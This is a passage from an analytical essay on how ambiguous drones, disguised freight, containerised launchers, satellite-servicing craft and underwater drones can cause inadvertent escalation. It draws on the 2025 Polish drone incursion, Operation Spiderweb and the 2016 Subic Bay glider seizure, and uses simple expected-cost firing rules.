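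On 11 September prosecutors said they had identified at least three Gerberas and several polystyrene drones among the wreckage in the Lublin region, none with explosives, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). Photographs showed that many of the drones carried extra fuel tanks instead. Tusk said that no drone found on Polish soil had a warhead. In November, however, Klisz said that even some of the decoys had carried explosives. According to Rzeczpospolita, the final findings were that most of the drones were unarmed, so Klisz could be right about a few.

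The prosecutors have not disclosed what, if anything, the drones that NATO shot down were carrying. Eurasia Daily Monitor reports that Poland judged only four drones to be a threat, and Fix and Dumbacher suggest that the defenders may have picked out the armed ones. No public evidence shows that the defenders could tell which drones were armed. They more likely chose their targets by where each drone was heading.

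That would also explain why the defenders held their fire so often. The rule from the opening section, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), implies that they should shoot at almost any cheap drone, but it leaves out the cost of firing. Call this cost *F*, and let it cover both the missile and the danger to people underneath. If the drone itself is worth nothing, and shots always hit, firing is the better choice only when *pH* is greater than *F*, or

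*p* > *F* / *H*.

Suppose *F* is $1 million. If an armed drone could do $10 million of damage where it is heading, the defender should fire once the chance that it is armed passes 10 per cent. If it is crossing empty fields and could do only $500,000 of damage, the defender should let it go even if it is certainly armed. General Wiesław Kukuła, a senior Polish commander, made a similar point when critics complained about expensive missiles, saying that what matters is the value of what the drone can destroy. The house in Wyryki-Wola shows that *F* can also be high.

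### A test, a detour or jamming

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the Kremlin wanted to test NATO's readiness. He and his Lithuanian and Ukrainian counterparts called the incursion a "deliberate and coordinated strike". The prosecutors' findings on motive are secret, but Rzeczpospolita reports investigators lean towards the view that it was a deliberate operation to check Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

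The physical evidence for a test is suggestive but not conclusive:

- Some of the drones contained Polish SIM cards. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) treats Polish and Lithuanian cards found in Russian drones that summer as signs of preparation. But a Polish card can also roam on Ukrainian networks, so it does not prove that a drone was meant for Poland.
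- The extra fuel tanks gave the drones the range to reach Poland. But a decoy bound for Lviv, the city in western Ukraine at the centre of that night's attack, would have needed extra fuel too.
- The incursion came just before Zapad-2025, a Russian and Belarusian military exercise. Eurasia Daily Monitor thinks an accident would be unlikely to coincide with it so neatly. This is weak evidence, since Russia was attacking Ukraine almost every night and an accident could have happened on any of them.

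Alternatively, Russian planners may have sent the drones through Belarusian and Polish airspace to approach western Ukraine from a less defended side. Some reports quote the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, as saying that the drones were deliberately put on this course "in order to fly into Ukraine". Several did cross Belarus first. But one came down near Elbląg, close to the Baltic coast and far from any route to Lviv, so a detour could explain the whole incursion only if some drones also lost their way.

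The chief of the general staff of Belarus, Pavel Muraveiko, said that Russian and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown the drones off course. He also said that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania, and had shot some of the drones down itself. Russia denied targeting Poland. It also implied that its drones could not fly that far, which is hard to reconcile with the account from Belarus, its ally, of Russian drones straying into Poland.

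*Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, 2025) reports that Russian propaganda channels blamed Ukraine, claiming that it had either jammed the drones or taken control of them. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said shortly afterwards that he did not know whether the incursion was intentional. President Trump said it could have been a mistake.

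### Can 19 drones get lost on the same night?

Sikorski argued that one or two drones might have crossed the border because of a malfunction, but that it "defies imagination" that 19 did so by accident. How unlikely 19 accidental crossings were depends on whether the drones went astray for separate reasons.

If 400 drones were in the air and each had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland through a fault of its own, an average of four would stray per night. *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) reports that earlier incidents had involved one or two drones, so an average of four is generous to the accident theory. The chance that 19 or more would stray on the same night is still only about 1 in 25 million. Sikorski was therefore right to reject the accident theory, provided that the faults were independent.

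Now suppose that one transmitter misled 40 drones on the same route and gave each an even chance of ending up in Poland. The chance that at least 19 would end up there is then 68 per cent. If interference on this scale happened on one night in 200, an accidental mass incursion would happen on roughly one night in 300. The number of drones therefore makes separate malfunctions very unlikely, but it is not enough to tell a shared accidental cause from an order to fly to Poland, because either would send many drones at once.

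How the drones navigate provides more evidence about their purpose. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Associated Press that a jammed drone would land or turn back, whereas a spoofed one could fly off course. Many military drones can also navigate without satellites, using gyroscopes and their last known position. Withington argued that such drones could have flown deep into Poland only if Russia had given them a mission there.

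Jamming could plausibly have sent a drone as cheap as the Gerbera off course. Eurasia Daily Monitor describes its electronics as very basic and easy for Ukraine to disrupt. Navigation by gyroscope also becomes less accurate the longer a drone flies, so a drone that lost its satellite signal could wander a long way before running out of fuel. But the whole incursion is harder to explain by jamming, because the drones took off from several Russian regions and from occupied Ukraine, crossed the border over a period of seven hours and fell in five Polish provinces. One spoofer feeding them all the same false position would probably have pushed them in similar directions.

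In spring 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian oil ports strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, and Finnish and Ukrainian officials blamed Russian jamming. Jamming can therefore send long-range drones into a neutral or allied country by accident, but these drones strayed only one or two at a time. On 1 September 2026, during another Ukrainian attack, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border, and only one crossed (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). The September 2025 incursion into Poland seems to be the only case on record of 19 or more drones scattering across one country in a single night.

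A deliberate test therefore seems more likely than an accident, though the public evidence does not prove it. A mixture of the two is also possible, in which Russian planners sent decoys close to the Polish border, knew that jamming would push some of them across, and did not care.

### Harmless machines and hostile intentions

The wreckage could show what the drones were able to do but not what their senders intended, and the two can differ. The drone that exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia, on 7 May 2026 was probably a Ukrainian weapon that nobody had aimed at Latvia. If Russia was testing Polish defences, by contrast, it used the Gerberas, which were foam dummies, for a hostile purpose.

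Drones do not need cameras for such a test. In *Testing the Threshold*, van den Berg and Stijnman (2025) suggest that Russia could learn about NATO's sensors, procedures and reaction times by watching how NATO responds. They also warn that repeated flights by dummy drones could make defenders less vigilant before a real attack, much as routine B-29 flights did over Japan in 1945.

Unarmed drones also make a test easier to deny. András Rácz of the German Council on Foreign Relations told the Kyiv Independent, in *'A careful calculation'*, that Russia chose drones without explosives, and routes that avoided large cities, to keep the risk of escalation low. If Klisz is right that some carried explosives, Russia was less careful than Rácz believes. Either way, sending the drones during an attack on Lviv gave Moscow a ready excuse.

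The excuse could help Russia even if Poland did not believe it, as long as the allies could not agree on what had happened. They did disagree in public. Poland said the incursion was deliberate, Trump said it might have been a mistake, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it "reckless" whether or not Russia intended it. Van den Berg and Stijnman point out that calling the incursion deliberate would have put pressure on NATO to respond in kind.

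Calling the drone incursion "reckless" let NATO condemn Russia without having to punish it. Doubt about who had given the orders similarly made it easier for Trump to hold back after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. The ambiguity that protected Russia also gave NATO a way to avoid escalation, but it made another test low-risk for Russia.

If the incursion was a test, it is not a clear case of inadvertent escalation, because a government testing air defences knows that it is close to a threshold and must expect that the defenders may shoot. If Russia foresaw the shots and the Article 4 consultations and accepted them, the incursion was deliberate escalation on a small scale.

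The escalation could still have become inadvertent. Rácz imagines an unarmed drone hitting a children's home or a power station, and he thinks Poland would then have had to invoke Article 5. Russia would have crossed a threshold it had meant to stay below. If the drones were lost, the escalation was accidental. Ambiguity about the drones' purpose played a limited part, because Poland would have objected to the incursion whatever they were carrying.

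### Shooting and holding fire in 2026

Armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement, so the best evidence of change is what pilots have done. Before September 2025, NATO countries had mostly responded to drone incursions by protesting publicly. Eastern Sentry then made responding to incursions a joint task rather than a largely national one, and shootdowns became more common.

On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 destroyed a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. In August a NATO fighter shot down a drone over Romania that a spokesperson said appeared to be Russian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*. By October Spanish F-18s were shooting down Russian drones over Romania, and crews were alerted every two days, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*.

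Pilots still do not always fire. The Turkish fighters scrambled over Estonia on 1 September did not. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in November Poland cleared a Russian drone to be shot down, then held fire when it turned east. Over Estonia in May, officials waited until the drone was away from people and buildings. Commanders in these cases used the time they had, and a drone's turning away was better evidence of its purpose than any marker could be. Sweden used a milder option in February 2026, when one of its patrol boats jammed a drone that had been launched from a Russian intelligence ship and was approaching Malmö, where a French aircraft carrier was anchored.

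Political and legal pressure now favours shooting drones down. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned in May after his forces failed to bring down the drones that crashed in the country, and the prime minister resigned in the crisis that followed. *Umorzone śledztwo w sprawie rosyjskich dronów. Prokuratura* (Puzio, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors concluded the soldiers who fired in September 2025 had acted out of necessity and within their powers. The prosecutors described the damage in Wyryki-Wola as an unavoidable consequence of a rapid response. Commanders deciding whether to fire in 2026 therefore had less to fear from a stray missile than in 2025, and more to fear from letting a drone through.

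As of early December 2026, no shootdown appears to have led Russia to attack a NATO country, or a NATO country to strike Russia. That fits the wargame finding that owners tolerate losing drones. But unlike the players, Russia can also deny that a drone was its own, as it did in 2015. NATO's responses have remained defensive even when allies suspected that Russia had acted deliberately. On 20 November, two Russian missiles and a suspected Russian drone crashed in Poland. Tusk said it looked like an intentional provocation, and Rutte called it a serious violation, according to Mediafax's *Alertă în Polonia* (2026).

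Shooting at the drones has not stopped the incursions either. *Russia Escalates Border Strikes as More Drones Enter NATO Airspace*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that both the incursions and Russian strikes on Ukraine's border crossings had increased in 2026. On 24 September Poland closed the airports at Lublin and Rzeszów and evacuated two border posts. Because Russian attacks closer to the border would send more stray drones across it anyway, the increase does not show that NATO's shots provoked Russia.

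The clearest threat of wider conflict came from the stray Ukrainian drones. Russian officials suggested that the Baltic states were letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, and on 31 March the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would respond to any country that did. In May eight Nordic and Baltic foreign ministers condemned Russian threats to use force against Latvia and other states in the region. Moscow may not have believed its accusation, but if it did and acted on it, Russia would be attacking a NATO member over drones that Russian jamming had probably sent there.

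## Supply vehicles that can carry out attacks

Most of the drones that entered Poland were unarmed aircraft that looked like weapons. Three months earlier, Ukraine had sent attack drones across Russia hidden in what looked like ordinary freight. The trucks had drivers, so they were not uncrewed systems, but anyone who passed one on the road could see it clearly and still not know its purpose.

### Operation Spiderweb

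On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small drones hidden in prefabricated wooden houses, which trucks had carried close to the bombers' bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the SBU used 117 drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the SBU targeted five bases, but that the attack on one, Ukrainka, failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

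Ukraine said it had destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. Independent counts are much lower. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed as many as 23. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* estimated that about a dozen were destroyed, 11 of them strategic bombers. Weaver's *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) put the confirmed minimum at eight Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. Russia had roughly 50 of each type of bomber and no longer builds either, so even the lowest count is a serious loss.

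Weaver found no evidence for the claim, made in some early commentary, that the drones were fully autonomous. The released footage suggests that an autopilot flew them towards the bases and that people then took over and picked the targets. The Insider reported that Zelensky likewise said the operation used as many operators as drones. The legal scholar Robert Lawless, in the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), cites reports that artificial intelligence steered some drones along planned routes after they lost their signal. The drones were therefore autonomous for part of the flight, much like a Reaper that has lost its link.

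The drivers apparently did not know their trucks' real purpose, according to relatives and Ukrainian officials cited in Meduza's *Russia to deploy war veterans to screen trucks entering city* (2026). One of the five drivers died, and Russia charged the other four with terrorism. If police had stopped them on the way, they would have said, sincerely, that they were delivering houses. A crew can usually give an observer some evidence about a vehicle's purpose, but only if they know it themselves.

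Spiderweb also came close to Posen's narrower kind of inadvertent escalation, because the Tu-95s can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional conflict, since Russian doctrine is aimed at the United States. One case is weak evidence for that conclusion, although limiting it to local wars is sensible. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines. Had Russia suspected the United States of sending the trucks during a crisis, it would have had more reason to fear that a larger attack was coming.

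### Ruse or perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. The article binds both Russia and Ukraine, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes. The United States has not joined the protocol and argues that the older customary rule covers killing and wounding but not capture.

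Davit Khachatryan illustrates the boundary in the Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026) with a First World War story that may not be true. Allied soldiers threw tins of meat into a German trench until the Germans began calling for more, and then threw a grenade. Khachatryan thinks this was lawful, though only just, because the Germans trusted the tins from experience and not because of any legal rule.

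This test is harder to apply to a truck. A guard may ignore it because trucks pass every day, and a ruse is allowed to exploit that expectation. The guard may also hold fire because the law protects civilians, and exploiting that protection looks more like perfidy. Most guards probably have both reasons and have never had to separate them.

A second defence of Spiderweb is that the article forbids using perfidy against people, and the SBU was targeting parked aircraft. Destroying an empty bomber would fall outside the ban however the drones arrived, though killing a mechanic on the wing would make the case harder. Lawless leaves the perfidy question to others, but he is clear that the bases and aircraft were lawful targets and that the law is much more tolerant of using civilian objects than of using civilians. An army does not usually break the law by putting a civilian truck to military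 use, but doing so makes the truck a lawful target.

The law therefore does little to protect ordinary transport from suspicion. Lawless expects more operations of this kind, because satellites and drones have made it harder to hide in other ways. Software could be deceived in the same way. Khachatryan imagines an autonomous defence system that has learned to treat certain behaviour as harmless, and an enemy that trains its forces to behave that way until they attack. He thinks this would almost certainly count as a ruse under current law too.

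### How one attack changes the odds for every later truck

After Spiderweb, Russian officials had good reason to be more suspicious of every truck, even though millions still carried only freight. A calculation with invented figures shows why.

Suppose that before the attack, officials thought there was a 2 per cent chance that Ukraine could hide drones in freight. Suppose also that, if it could, 1 in 100,000 trucks near an air base would be carrying them. The chance that any given truck was carrying drones was then 2 per cent of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 5 million. After a single attack, officials know that the method exists, so the chance rises fiftyfold to 1 in 100,000 for every truck at once. The increase would have been larger if they had thought the method less likely. A second attack would raise the chance much less, because officials would already know that the method exists.

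Suspicion also fades slowly. Officials who later wonder whether Ukraine has given up the method would have to search about 69,000 trucks and find nothing to halve the odds that Ukraine still uses it. The true rate may also change, since other groups may copy the attack and searches may deter it.

Whether officials should act on the new suspicion depends on what they can do about it. Suppose a hostile truck near a base would do $100 million of damage and a search costs $300 in labour and delay. Before the attack, the expected damage per truck was $20, so a search wasn't worth the cost. The expected damage is now $1,000, which justifies a search. But if killing an innocent driver and destroying the load counts as a $5 million loss, the firing rule from the opening section permits shooting only when the chance of attack is at least 4.8 per cent, thousands of times higher than the chance officials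 now face.

This roughly matches what happened. Weaver described reports of huge traffic jams within days as Russian police inspected trucks. Later in 2025, police were stopping every truck on the roads around Moscow, including small ones, to look for drones disguised as cargo, according to Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian opposition news site. A quick look may not be enough, because the drones had been hidden under a false top. Weaver thinks it would take careful measurement or an X-ray to tell such a load from a normal one.

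### The value of ordinary traffic

One objection is that no country can afford to treat its own freight as hostile. Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than 6 million 20-foot containers a year, and Weaver considers it impossible to search them all. Even at $300 each, the searches would cost $1.8 billion a year. Most of the containers would also be far from any worthwhile target. On the figures above, a truck that could do only $1 million of damage at its destination has an expected cost of $10, which is less than the $300 search, so the police should let it through without one.

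The objection is right about traffic as a whole, but it doesn't rule out selective restrictions. In July 2026 the Siberian city of Kemerovo banned heavy trucks that were only passing through, but kept the traffic it needed by admitting those with waybills (cargo documents) from local companies. The regional governor cited drone strikes, but also pollution and road damage, so security may have been partly a convenient reason. Meduza reports that veterans of the war in Ukraine were to help the police enforce the ban.

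The governor's exemption is a weak security measure because it relies on a waybill, which a determined attacker could probably obtain. A waybill is a signal in Jervis's sense, and the SBU had already gotten Russian drivers to carry its cargo.

The value of supply traffic protects it from attack only when the side that suspects it also benefits from it. Russia has every reason to search its own trucks instead of destroying them. Ukrainian drone crews watching a road in occupied territory have less reason to be careful about Russian freight, and they cannot search it. Khomenko reports in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* (UNITED24 Media) that Russian forces have repainted military trucks to look civilian and moved fuel in civilian vehicles. Each disguised truck that Ukraine discovers makes real civilian trucks in the area less safe.

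The side that uses the disguise may also avoid most of the harm it causes. Ukraine exploited Russia's trust in Russian freight, so Russia suffered most of the delays. A country that hid weapons in its own exports would suffer much more than Ukraine did, because its customers would start inspecting its shipments.

### Launchers in shipping containers

The same problem exists at sea, where several countries have built missile launchers that fit inside or among standard shipping containers. Sutton's *Chinese Q Ship* reports that Israel test-fired a ballistic missile from a merchant ship in 2017 and again in 2020, and that Iran did so from a converted merchant vessel in 2024. Russian and Turkish firms have also offered containerised missiles.

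In December 2025 photographs showed the Zhong Da 79, a 97-metre Chinese cargo ship, moored in Shanghai with 60 launch tubes in containers on its deck. In *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges*, Rogoway (2025) noted that this was two-thirds as many tubes as an early American Arleigh Burke destroyer has. The ship also had large radars, decoy launchers and guns for shooting down missiles. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026) reported that within days most of the tubes had been replaced by a catapult for launching jet drones. An assessment of the ship's purpose based on the first photographs would therefore have been out of date within days.

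It is not clear how much of this works. Rogoway asked whether the ship was a working demonstrator or a mock-up, and whether it had the computer systems needed to use its radars and missiles together. Sutton thinks the equipment is probably real, partly because one gun was heavy enough to bend the container under it.

Sutton also doubts that the containers are meant as a disguise. A cargo ship with a frigate's radar on its deck is conspicuous, and containers are a convenient way to load and attach equipment. This seems right for the Zhong Da 79, but he adds that the greater threat would come from spreading the systems over many ships. Ambiguity would also be worst in that case, because a vessel with three launchers among a thousand ordinary containers, and no radar of its own, would look like any other container ship.

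Western and allied manufacturers are also building weapons that fit in containers or on pallets. *Kongsberg demonstrates containerised ‘NSM in a box’* (Scott, 2026) describes a Norwegian anti-ship missile launcher that can sit on land, on a truck or on a ship. *BAE containerised 40mm gun could arm merchant ships* (Allison, 2026) describes a naval gun that its maker offers for commercial vessels too. South Korea's Hanwha fired a guided missile from a ship off Mississippi, according to *Hanwha Test-Fires Palletized Missile Launcher from Ship Off Mississippi Coast* (Schuler, 2026). The US Navy already has a containerised launcher, and *U.S. Navy deploys containerizes launching system* (DVIDS, 2026) shows crews loading it onto a transport plane for an exercise in the far north of Europe.

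Critics exaggerate the peacetime risk when they object that such weapons would turn every merchant ship into a target. Suppose that sinking an innocent ship, including the loss of its crew and of cargo owned in many countries, counts as a loss of $500 million, and that a hidden launcher could sink a $2 billion destroyer. Under the firing rule, a navy would then fire only if the chance of attack were at least 20 per cent, and no navy could reasonably believe the chance was that high for a random container ship. During a war over Taiwan, however, a navy might well believe it was that high for a Chinese cargo ship near the landing beaches.

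There is some historical support for the critics' view. In the First World War, Britain used Q-ships, which were merchant ships with hidden guns, to lure German submarines to the surface and sink them. This gave submarine commanders one more reason to attack merchant ships without warning. Germany wanted to destroy the trade these ships carried, so the trade's value did not deter the commanders from attacking.

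China has much more to lose from such suspicion than Ukraine did, because its economy depends on foreign ports accepting its ships. This is a good reason to expect China not to hide launchers in ordinary traffic before a war, though it would matter less once a blockade had stopped the trade. Soviet tanker aircraft had visible features that distinguished them from bombers under the SALT II treaty, but nothing on the outside of a closed container shows whether it holds a launcher.

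### Satellites that refuel, inspect and move others

Servicing craft are satellites that approach other satellites to inspect, refuel or move them. Nobody can open one in orbit the way police can open a truck or customs officers can open at least some containers, so observers have to judge it almost entirely by how it moves and what its owner says.

China's Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 are the best-known recent examples. In 2022 Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the geostationary belt, the ring about 36,000 kilometres up where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. China launched Shijian-25 in January 2025 to test orbital refueling, according to Xinhua's *China launches test satellite for orbital refueling* (2025). The two craft drifted towards each other for months, seem to have rehearsed a docking in June and docked in July, according to China in Space's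 *China Appears to Have Refueled a Geostationary Satellite in World-Leading Test*. On 29 November a Swiss tracking company saw that they had separated.

It is not even certain what Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 did together. *China's Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 satellites separated after alleged refueling tests* noted that neither the Chinese space agency nor the manufacturer had commented since the launch. In September 2026, *Космическая бензоколонка*, in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described a journal article that said Shijian-25 had given 142 kilograms of fuel to a different satellite, BeiDou-2 G7, in February 2025. The article gave few technical details. Shijian-25 may have refueled both satellites, but outsiders who tracked the craft for a year still cannot say for certain which satellites received fuel.

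A Pentagon report warned that the craft could grapple and disable other countries' satellites in a war, according to SatNews (2025). The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* makes the same point about China's "inspection and repair" systems in general.

Supply vehicles cause worry because a refuelling mission and an attack can follow the same path until the craft takes hold of its target. The craft first moves to a slightly different orbit from the target's. Lower orbits are faster, so a craft 100 kilometres below the geostationary belt gains about 1.3 degrees a day and needs four weeks to catch a satellite a tenth of the way round ahead of it. It then moves into nearly the same orbit as the target and stays close by. Finally it approaches slowly, matches any rotation and takes hold. After that, a refuelling craft pumps fuel, while an attacking craft breaks an antenna or drags the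 satellite away.

A cooperative satellite is easier to approach and capture because it holds still and reports its position, while an uncooperative one may manoeuvre away. A dead satellite provides no help either, yet Shijian-21 moved one. Clearing debris is therefore closer to practice for an attack than refuelling a cooperative satellite is. An attacker can also be less precise than a refueller, who must leave the satellite working.

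American craft raise the same doubts. In 2007 two satellites in the Orbital Express programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, transferred fuel in low orbit. Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles docked with two commercial satellites in 2020 and 2021 and took over their steering, although neither satellite had been designed for docking. The US military has also flown inspection satellites near the geostationary belt since 2014. A Chinese officer watching one of these approach would have to rely on American assurances about its purpose.

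The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned in its *Space Threat Assessment* (2025) that others could easily confuse commercial servicing with an attack, which could lead to unintended escalation in a crisis. But a satellite's owner knows whether it ordered a refuelling, so it will not mistake an unexpected spacecraft for one sent to refuel its satellite. It will more likely wonder whether the spacecraft is there to observe the satellite, to attack it, or is only passing on its way to a customer.

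A satellite's owner often has weeks to ask about an approaching craft's purpose, far longer than an air-defence crew gets. But once a craft has settled 10 kilometres away, it could reach the satellite in under three hours at one metre a second. Greg Gillinger's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (Integrity Flash, 2026) reports that in November two Chinese satellites moved into an extended close formation. Gillinger considers this skill a prerequisite for inspecting, shadowing, servicing or attacking another object. The owner can move its satellite away, but that burns fuel, which often limits how long a satellite lasts, so a rival could shorten the satellite's life just by repeatedly frightening the owner into moving it.

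There is no public record of a servicing craft disabling another country's satellite, so Operation Spiderweb has no known equivalent in orbit. But a US announcement may have had a similar, weaker effect. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" (Heath, 2026, *US reveals it has space weapons in orbit*). Officials did not explain what the weapons were or how they worked (Scripps News, 2026, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). Rivals now know that some American satellites are weapons but not which ones, so they have more reason to suspect any that can manoeuvre. A Chinese military commentator compared Washington to a thief shouting "stop thief" (quoted in Deng, 2026, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*).

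Suspicion would matter most around the satellites that detect missile launches, some of which are in geostationary orbit. During a crisis, a government that saw an unknown craft approach one of them might fear that someone was about to blind the satellite before a nuclear attack, even if the craft's owner only wanted to photograph it.

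## Underwater drones and nuclear submarines

A government can usually track an unknown spacecraft approaching one of its satellites, but it may not detect an unknown vehicle under water. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles survive by hiding, so a foreign drone near one could alarm the country that owns the submarine as much as an unknown spacecraft near a warning satellite would. However, the best-documented dispute over an underwater drone concerned a slow, unarmed instrument.

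### The glider off Subic Bay

On 15 December 2016, the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed American survey ship, was recovering two ocean gliders about 93 kilometres northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy submarine-rescue ship lowered a small boat, and its crew took one of the gliders. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) cites a Pentagon spokesman who said the Chinese crew replied, "We are returning to normal operations," and sailed away.

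A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, while its wings carry it slowly forward. This one was 3 metres long and measured salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. It was autonomous, and had just completed a "pre-programmed military oceanographic survey route", according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). White and Roskar, of the Consortium for Ocean Leadership, called such gliders purely scientific instruments and pointed out that they are sold commercially.

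China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). *Trump's drone tweet 'inaccurate'* (Zhang, 2016) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying, who compared this to finding something in the street and checking who owned it before giving it back. Both ministries also objected to American military surveys in "Chinese waters", but the seizure took place outside even the nine-dash line, which marks China's broad claims in the South China Sea (*United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone*, 2017). When reporters asked what the drone had been doing, Hua told them to ask the US military.

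The Chinese crew very likely knew whose glider it was. The incident took place within 500 yards, while the owner was on the radio. According to DW's *China seizes US naval underwater vessel* (2016), an American official said the glider was marked in English as US property, with instructions not to remove it from the water.

China's motive is less clear. Lawfare's *Water Wars* collected several explanations that week. One security expert thought China saw the glider as a threat to its nuclear submarines in the area, while others thought Beijing was warning President-elect Trump over Taiwan. The Pentagon did not know whether the ship's crew or senior officials had made the decision. When Hua was asked whether the incident was a misjudgment or an order, she said people were reading too much into it, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Downplays S. China Sea Drone Incident*.

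China handed the glider to an American destroyer on 19 December, near the site of the seizure. Hua said that smooth communication between the two militaries had helped to prevent miscalculation. Two American naval lawyers, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), had wanted a firmer response. In *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, they urged Washington to warn that it would treat any future interference as a hostile act and might respond in self-defence. Under such a policy, picking up another glider could have led to fighting.

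### Why navies measure water temperature

The two governments broadly agreed on what kind of device it was but disagreed about its purpose. Examining it could not settle the disagreement, because oceanographers and submarine crews need the same measurements.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, and faster where the water is warmer, saltier or deeper. It also bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Suppose a tropical sea cools steadily from 28°C at the surface to 15°C at a depth of 200 metres. The speed of sound then falls from about 1,540 to 1,509 metres a second. If a ship's sonar sends out a pulse horizontally at the surface, its angle below the horizontal, *θ*, at any depth follows from

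cos *θ* = *c* / *c*₀,

where *c* is the speed of sound at that depth and *c*₀ the speed at the surface. At 200 metres the pulse is heading downwards at nearly 12 degrees, and it has travelled only about 2 kilometres from the ship. Shallower water at that distance lies in an acoustic shadow, which the sonar barely reaches.

A climate scientist can use these temperatures to estimate how much heat the sea has absorbed, a submarine captain to find the shadow, and a submarine hunter to decide how deep to lower a sonar. So even if White and Roskar are right that a glider contains no spying equipment, China could be right that the survey had military value.

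### Large uncrewed submarines

A 3-metre glider is too small to carry a heavy torpedo, but larger underwater drones can carry weapons. Horowitz (2026) describes several in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission. Information about the Chinese craft is sparse, and analysts infer most of what they say about the payloads from the size and shape of the craft.

| Craft | Length | Reported or likely uses |
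|---|---|---|
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | Surveillance, minelaying, electronic warfare, attacks on ships and submarines |
| Two Chinese designs on test in 2025 | About 40 m | Long-range surveillance, mines, torpedoes, launching smaller drones |
| AJX-002 (China) | 17–20 m | Surveillance equipment, mines or torpedoes |
| HSU-100 (China) | Similar to AJX-002 | Probably mainly surveillance, judging by its two masts |
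| UUV-300 (China) | 11.5 m | Torpedoes, according to the model exhibited in 2024 |

An observer may not be able to tell whether a large submarine has a crew. Naval News cautiously called one of China's 40-metre craft a submarine in January 2025, then reported in September that it was uncrewed, in *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea*. Two smaller Chinese drones were at the Sanya naval base from spring 2021, but the public did not learn of them until September 2022, according to Naval News' *China's Secret Extra-Large Submarine Drone Program Revealed* (2022). In June 2026, satellite images showed a new Chinese submarine without the usual tower on top. Its hull broadly resembles an uncrewed design proposed by a Chinese shipbuilder, according to The War Zone's *New Large Chinese Submarine With Very Unique Feature* (2026).

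A photograph of a submarine or drone in port can show its masts, hatches and torpedo openings, but once it dives, an observer has little except sound to identify it. Finabel (2026) notes that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish ballistic missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. Passive sonar is therefore unlikely to reveal what is inside a drone's payload bay. A drone placing a sensor on the seabed might also behave like one laying a mine, since both would slow down near the bottom and release an object.

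A large underwater drone might even be nuclear-armed. Russia's Poseidon is 24 metres long, close to the length of an Orca, and Horowitz reports that it can carry a conventional or a nuclear payload. It runs on nuclear power, so it probably sounds different from a battery-powered drone, but the sound would not show whether its payload was nuclear.

Horowitz thinks uncertainty about where China's underwater systems are, and what they carry, helps China. It may make rivals more cautious, which makes ambiguity "a strategic asset". That caution could keep an American submarine out of the Taiwan Strait. But a captain who meets an unknown drone at close range might decide it is safer to shoot, and Horowitz gives no case that shows which reaction is more common.

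### From a survey drone to a nuclear alert

Ballistic missile submarines carry over two-thirds of America's deployed nuclear warheads, according to testimony by Wolfe (2026) of the Navy command responsible for their missiles. Anything that seems to threaten these submarines could cause inadvertent escalation in Posen's narrower, nuclear sense.

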